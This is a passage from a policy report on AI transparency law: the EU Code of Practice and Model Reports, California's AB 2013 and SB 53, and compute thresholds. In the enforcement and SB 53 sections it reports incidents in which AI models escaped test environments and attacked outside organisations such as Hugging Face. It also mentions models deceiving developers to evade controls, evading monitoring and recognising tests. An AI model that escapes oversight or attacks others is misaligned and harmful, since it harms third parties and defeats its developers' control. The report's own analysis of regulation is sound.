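| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Measures to detect illegal or unsuitable data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days | Range | No |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training, computation used to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

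Downstream developers should receive the fields meant for them without asking. They can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. Regulators receive their fields only when the AI Office asks, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary for a particular task. The model's developer must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

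The form's fields nearly all concern openness or provenance, and they cover provenance well. Everyone gets the name of the base model, for example, which NIST's draft leaves optional. It is harder to explain why regulators get the hash but downstream developers don't, since downstream developers are the ones who download the file and need to check it.

The form has no field for test results, so a developer in the lower tier could complete it without reporting any. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, which sets out the minimum contents, lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. Oliver and Bommasani warn that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still ask for results that a developer relying on the form might not have.

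Bias appears in the lower tier only through the training data. Annex XI requires "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable", and the form recommends about 200 words on whatever the developer did. A developer that did nothing can say so. The answer wouldn't show whether the finished model works worse for some groups of people, which is what Mitchell and colleagues most wanted model cards to report. A clinic building a product on Heron, the imaginary language model, wouldn't see the answer, because it goes only to regulators. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the minimum list for downstream developers, includes how the model's developer curated the data but doesn't mention bias.

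### The Safety and Security Model Report

Developers of models with systemic risk need the same form and two longer documents, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. A safety and security framework explains how the company manages serious risks in general. A Model Report, which the AI Office must receive before release, applies the framework to a particular model. It contains:

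- how the developer built the model, how people will use it and how it should behave, including the topics it should refuse
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail
- every evaluation result relevant to a systemic risk, with the methods, scoring and any human baselines
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each of those evaluations
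- the safeguards and their limitations
- the attackers that the company's security should keep out, and how it does so
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Several of these items address weaknesses in public system cards. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only its best examples. The Code also asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 did not specify what RNA score would have changed the company's conclusion about biological weapons. A good Model Report would come closer to doing so, although the company still chooses its own tiers.

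The Code's security rules mainly concern theft of the weights. A developer can stop protecting the weights once it has published them, and doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one people can already download. Both exceptions make sense because a thief would gain little. But these rules don't help users check that a downloaded file is genuine.

After release, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's criteria. Evaluators who follow the rules may publish their findings, and the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. Outsiders can rely on this more than on an invitation that a company can decline to renew, although the company still sets the criteria for selecting evaluators.

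### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation or inform downstream developers. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

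These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source AI Definition because they don't require training code or a detailed description of the data. BLOOM probably still doesn't meet them, because its licence forbids some harmful uses.

The exemption makes most sense for facts that the release itself reveals. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, so documenting the number adds little. But the weights don't show where the training data came from, which is a good reason to keep the public summary. They also don't show how the developer looked for bias or how much computation it used, and the exemption removes the requirement to document those facts too.

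The exemption ends at systemic risk, which is sensible because nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights after release.

Two examples show how much depends on the tier. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Suppose Heron has 7 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The developer publishes the weights, architecture and instructions under the Apache 2.0 licence, so it has to provide only a copyright policy and a training summary. It doesn't have to tell anyone that testers got Heron to produce working malware in 11 of 400 attempts. If it changes the licence to forbid commercial use, it loses the exemption and has to document the model for regulators and downstream developers,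 but the form has no field for the malware result.

Heron Max is a larger model, with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold, so the exemption doesn't apply even though the licence is the same. A developer that follows the Code must finish its framework at least two weeks before launch and send the AI Office a Model Report. In the report, the developer must include the malware results and explain why the risk is acceptable when anyone can retrain the weights. If it can't, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back. It could offer Heron Max only as a hosted service at first.

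People who adapt a model usually have no such duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies or fine-tunes a model counts as its provider only in exceptional cases, and Oliver and Bommasani limit the modifier's documentation to the modification. This spares thousands of hobbyists these duties, but the law then doesn't require a record of most steps in a long chain of derived models.

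### Costs and gaps below the threshold

The form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, a tenth of the average system card that Campsie and colleagues measured, and Annex XI lets developers scale the contents to a model's "size and risk profile". Supporters of tiers argue that small companies and non-profits can't do as much documentation work as large laboratories, but a team that kept records during training could probably complete the form in a few days. Without those records, it would have the same trouble as the IBM developers who tried to reconstruct their work for FactSheets.

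Safety testing costs far more. Few university groups could recruit biologists to plan a simulated attack, and requiring this of models like Heron would discourage the release of many harmless ones. The Code also lets smaller companies with systemic-risk models give less detail in their reports.

The open-source exemption is less well targeted at the most burdensome documents. It removes a form that mostly covers facts developers already know, but keeps the copyright policy and training summary, which may require legal advice and could attract lawsuits. These remain because they protect writers, artists and other rights holders, who need the information whether or not a model is open.

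A sharp threshold also leaves gaps, because the amount of computation used in training is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. If methods improved twice, each time cutting the computation needed to a third, a developer could build a model as capable as Heron Max with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That model would fall into the lower tier, and if it were open it would need no form either, even though it could write malware just as well.

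The Commission can designate such a model, but officials first have to notice it. The exemption makes this harder because developers report training computation on the form. For an open model slightly below the threshold, the AI Office has to request this figure on its own initiative.

### Confidential reports

Confidential filing lets regulators see evidence that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Heron Max's developer could show the AI Office samples of the malware its model wrote and details of its training methods. The Act requires officials to keep such information confidential. If every report had to be public, companies would probably leave out much of what regulators need.

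The drawback is that very few people read the reports, whereas researchers and rivals scrutinize public reports for free. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

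The training summaries show how publication helps with enforcement. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only superficial summaries or none. Journalists could find this out because the summaries have to be public, but they can't check whether a company's Model Report is equally superficial.

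Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to reduce systemic risks, and not for models that qualify as similarly safe to an earlier one. Apparently, no company had published a full Model Report by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore rely on system cards, whose contents companies largely choose.

Officials also need a way to check what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Publishing more would help verify test results that outsiders can repeat, but checking how much computation a company used requires access to its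 records.

### Signatories and refusals

In September 2026, the Commission's list named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign and complained that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not on the list either.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to TechInformed, it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". It was therefore willing to write the long safety report but objected to the chapters containing the short form and the copyright rules. This fits the reluctance to discuss training data that Wan and colleagues found across the industry, and suggests that a narrow scope isn't always the one companies find easiest to accept.

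A company that refuses the Code still has all its legal duties. The Commission then has to assess whatever other evidence of compliance the company provides, which makes companies harder to compare.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

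The EU's recent package of amendments, the digital omnibus on AI, left the four basic duties in place. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in sensitive uses, to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives national authorities little reason to request the documentation forms for now, because they would mainly use them to check high-risk systems built on general-purpose models.

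Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release.

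In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, states that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. If so, the companies had not given the regulator what it needed, even though both are known for long safety reports. The Commission later asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed in response.

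Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and by 6 December it had not opened an investigation into either company.

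Legal experts doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and both companies were testing their models at the time. If the experts are right, the Commission may be unable to penalise a company for what its model does during internal tests, even when the model attacks somebody outside the company. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

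## California's two disclosure laws: training data and catastrophic risk

California covers training data and catastrophic risk in two separate laws, while the EU covers both in one. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to publish a report with each release, and those with the most revenue must include their findings on catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to write one of these documents, both or neither.

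### AB 2013: twelve facts about training data

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and its duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The main section, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces, requires a developer to post the summary on its website before it makes a generative AI system available to Californians, even free of charge. The duty reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022, and it applies again whenever the developer substantially modifies one. The summary must cover:

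- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- the types of data points
- whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
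- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is either security or operating aircraft, and systems built for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. It has no exemption for small developers or open models. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. A student who fine-tunes Heron, the imaginary language model, and puts the result online would therefore seem to need a summary, whereas EU law usually would not require one.

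However, the list doesn't include the base model. The student could describe the new training data in full without mentioning Heron, so a reader might not learn which earlier models the new one was built on.

Perkins Coie also quotes a broader aim, to help people compare competing systems and compensate for their shortcomings. A data summary can do this only indirectly. If it showed that Heron was trained mostly on native speakers' writing, a clinic might suspect that Heron would misjudge messages from second-language speakers, but the clinic would need test results to know how often.

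The words "high-level summary" also let companies largely decide how much detail to give. In its September 2026 system card, for example, Anthropic answers the questions about sources and synthetic data only in the broadest terms and doesn't give the number of data points. IBM has probably published most of what the list requires, since it scored on every question about inputs in the 2025 transparency index. Mistral could not offer its models to Californians and keep its policy of saying nothing about its training datasets.

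xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through general consumer law.

### SB 53: reports on the largest models

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to far fewer companies. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

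| Document | Who must write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Release report: website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | Anyone |
| Additions to the release report: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the part played by outside evaluators, other steps taken under the company's framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone |
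| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days | Every frontier developer | The same office |

The basic release report contains no test results. A company with $400 million in revenue could release a model as powerful as any in the world and publish only the model's languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. A large developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were.

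The law does not exempt open-weight models. It applies when a developer makes a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The description helps readers interpret the redactions, but they still have to trust that it is accurate.

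The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% of turnover under the EU's rules. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

### Which harms count

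SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute materially to it in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
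- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in the value of shares.

Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice to millions of people, and 500 of them are seriously hurt over a year. That is ten times the casualty threshold, but the harm comes from many separate conversations and fits none of the three categories. Heron's high error rate for second-language speakers is even further outside the definition. A large frontier developer can comply fully without testing for bias, wrong medical advice, harm to children or the hijacking of agents by planted instructions. AB 2013 doesn't fill this gap because it requires no tests.

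The definition also covers less hacking than it first appears to. If a criminal directs an attack and uses Heron only to write the malware, a person is overseeing the attack, so the second category doesn't seem to apply. The first category covers only weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the law therefore excludes expert help to human hackers even when the damage exceeds $1 billion, although the Legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers.

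The Legislature explained in its findings why it limited the law. It called for "targeted interventions" that balance benefits against risks, and for monitoring the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies with less advanced models. It also acknowledged that those companies' models may become catastrophically dangerous, and that the state may then need another law.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) offers another defence, arguing that lawmakers have to choose between acting before they understand a risk and acting too late. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. This is a good reason to start with disclosure but a weaker one for leaving out everyday harms, because lawmakers need evidence about those too, and tests for many of them are cheaper and better established than tests for catastrophic harms.

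Politics also shaped SB 53. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) lists changes that legislators made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped mandatory independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the changes as a weakening of the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

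Supporters of the narrow definition can answer that California regulates everyday harms through other laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers, among other subjects. These laws may well protect people better than a longer release report would. But a hospital can't learn from a fraud law how often a model makes mistakes, so the law can't replace test results published with the model.

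Within a year, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and Wiener called the omission a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, unless a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This exception doesn't apply to tests designed to provoke that behaviour. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore easily fall outside the definition.

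Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed.

### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

In 2025, OpenAI could justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card by saying it wasn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on whether its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, rather than on the company's own judgement.

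On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that cast doubt on this number. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the law counts operations the same way, most of that year's Claude models were not frontier models under California law.

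Anthropic's figure and the statute appear to count nearly the same training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the stages after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. These later stages include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. If the figure covered only pretraining, the full total might exceed the statute's threshold. The statute also counts later stages, adding the original training run to any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

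This running total could still catch some models. Heron Max, the larger imaginary model, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If its developer improves it twice, using 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations each time, the total is:

3.6 × 10²⁵ + 3.5 × 10²⁵ + 3.5 × 10²⁵ = 1.06 × 10²⁶

The third version is a frontier model even though each stage used only about a third of the threshold. Anthropic may not have counted earlier versions this way in its statement, so a few of its models could exceed the threshold after all.

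The statute doesn't mention the computation used to produce training data. A developer can use a huge model to write training examples for a smaller one, as DeepSeek did with R1. The smaller model then benefits from the huge model's training, but on the natural reading of the statute, only the smaller model's own training counts toward its compute total.

A developer otherwise covered by SB 53 doesn't have to publish a release report or risk assessment for a model below the computation threshold for frontier models. The state encourages but doesn't require the developer to report incidents involving such models. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies only to frontier models. Whistleblower protections are broader, because that part of the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no minimum amount of computation.

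Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, points out that the word "most" is consistent with Fable and Mythos, the company's strongest models, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the law would still cover the models that matter most, for now. But Nesov is guessing from indirect evidence, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

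By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A computation threshold does well on the first two criteria but is hard to verify, because outsiders such as Nesov can only estimate how much computation a company used. The department stopped accepting comments in June, six months before Kaplan's article.

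Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations would match the EU's threshold and bring in Heron Max. It would also cover more companies, but the heavier duties would still apply only to those above the revenue threshold. As training became more efficient, capable models would again fall below the compute threshold.

Another possibility is to measure pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories use it to set common limits on development. Laboratories rarely share such data, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan's data show why pretraining loss would make a poor test of which models need safety reports. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal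 capability index, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that includes tests of the finished model's abilities and of how well it can evade monitoring. Such tests are closer to the danger, but developers can't run them before training, so they wouldn't know in advance whether the law covered them.

A simpler change would require every large frontier developer to report on each new general-purpose model that is about as capable as its existing frontier models. Revenue is much easier to check than computation, and the company would already know it was covered. This would still miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition burdens relatively harmless models, which is a reason to compare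 capability as well as check revenue.

Changing which developers SB 53 covers requires a new law. An early version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust this, but legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the department. Even the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours the limited scope, argues that the law's value depends on keeping the definition of the frontier up to date.

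### Reports published in 2026

SB 53 lets companies put the required information in a system card, so the reports rarely look like responses to a law. Anthropic's and OpenAI's September cards both cover weapons, hacking and automated AI research at far greater length than the summaries the law requires. They also report on bias or mental health, which the law doesn't require. The role of outside evaluators is the hardest part to compare, because a company can name an organisation without explaining what access it had or what it was allowed to publish.

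Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case about misaligned models in eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A section on limitations lists ways the claims could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also covers the company's own use of its models, about which the state otherwise receives information only in confidence.

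Readers can challenge a specific claim in such a report more easily than a paragraph stating that the overall risk is low. That paragraph would satisfy SB 53 as long as it fairly summarised the assessment and its results. So far, the law has probably had the most effect on companies that used to publish little. xAI published its first extensive documentation with Grok 4.6 in August 2026, seven months after the duties began, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

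### New York, Washington and California's next proposals

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three. All three focus on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, so a company that prepares for one has done much of the preparation for the others.

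Federal law could override all of these. In mid-2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's spending package, as Government Technology reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force a year later. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead.

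On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended baseline safety standards for all AI developers in California, including independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Newsom had recently signed two bills that prepare for outside checks, one on organisations that verify model safety and one creating a register of AI auditors. The recommendations need legislation, and until the Legislature acts, a developer below the 10²⁶ threshold has no duty under SB 53 to publish a safety test.
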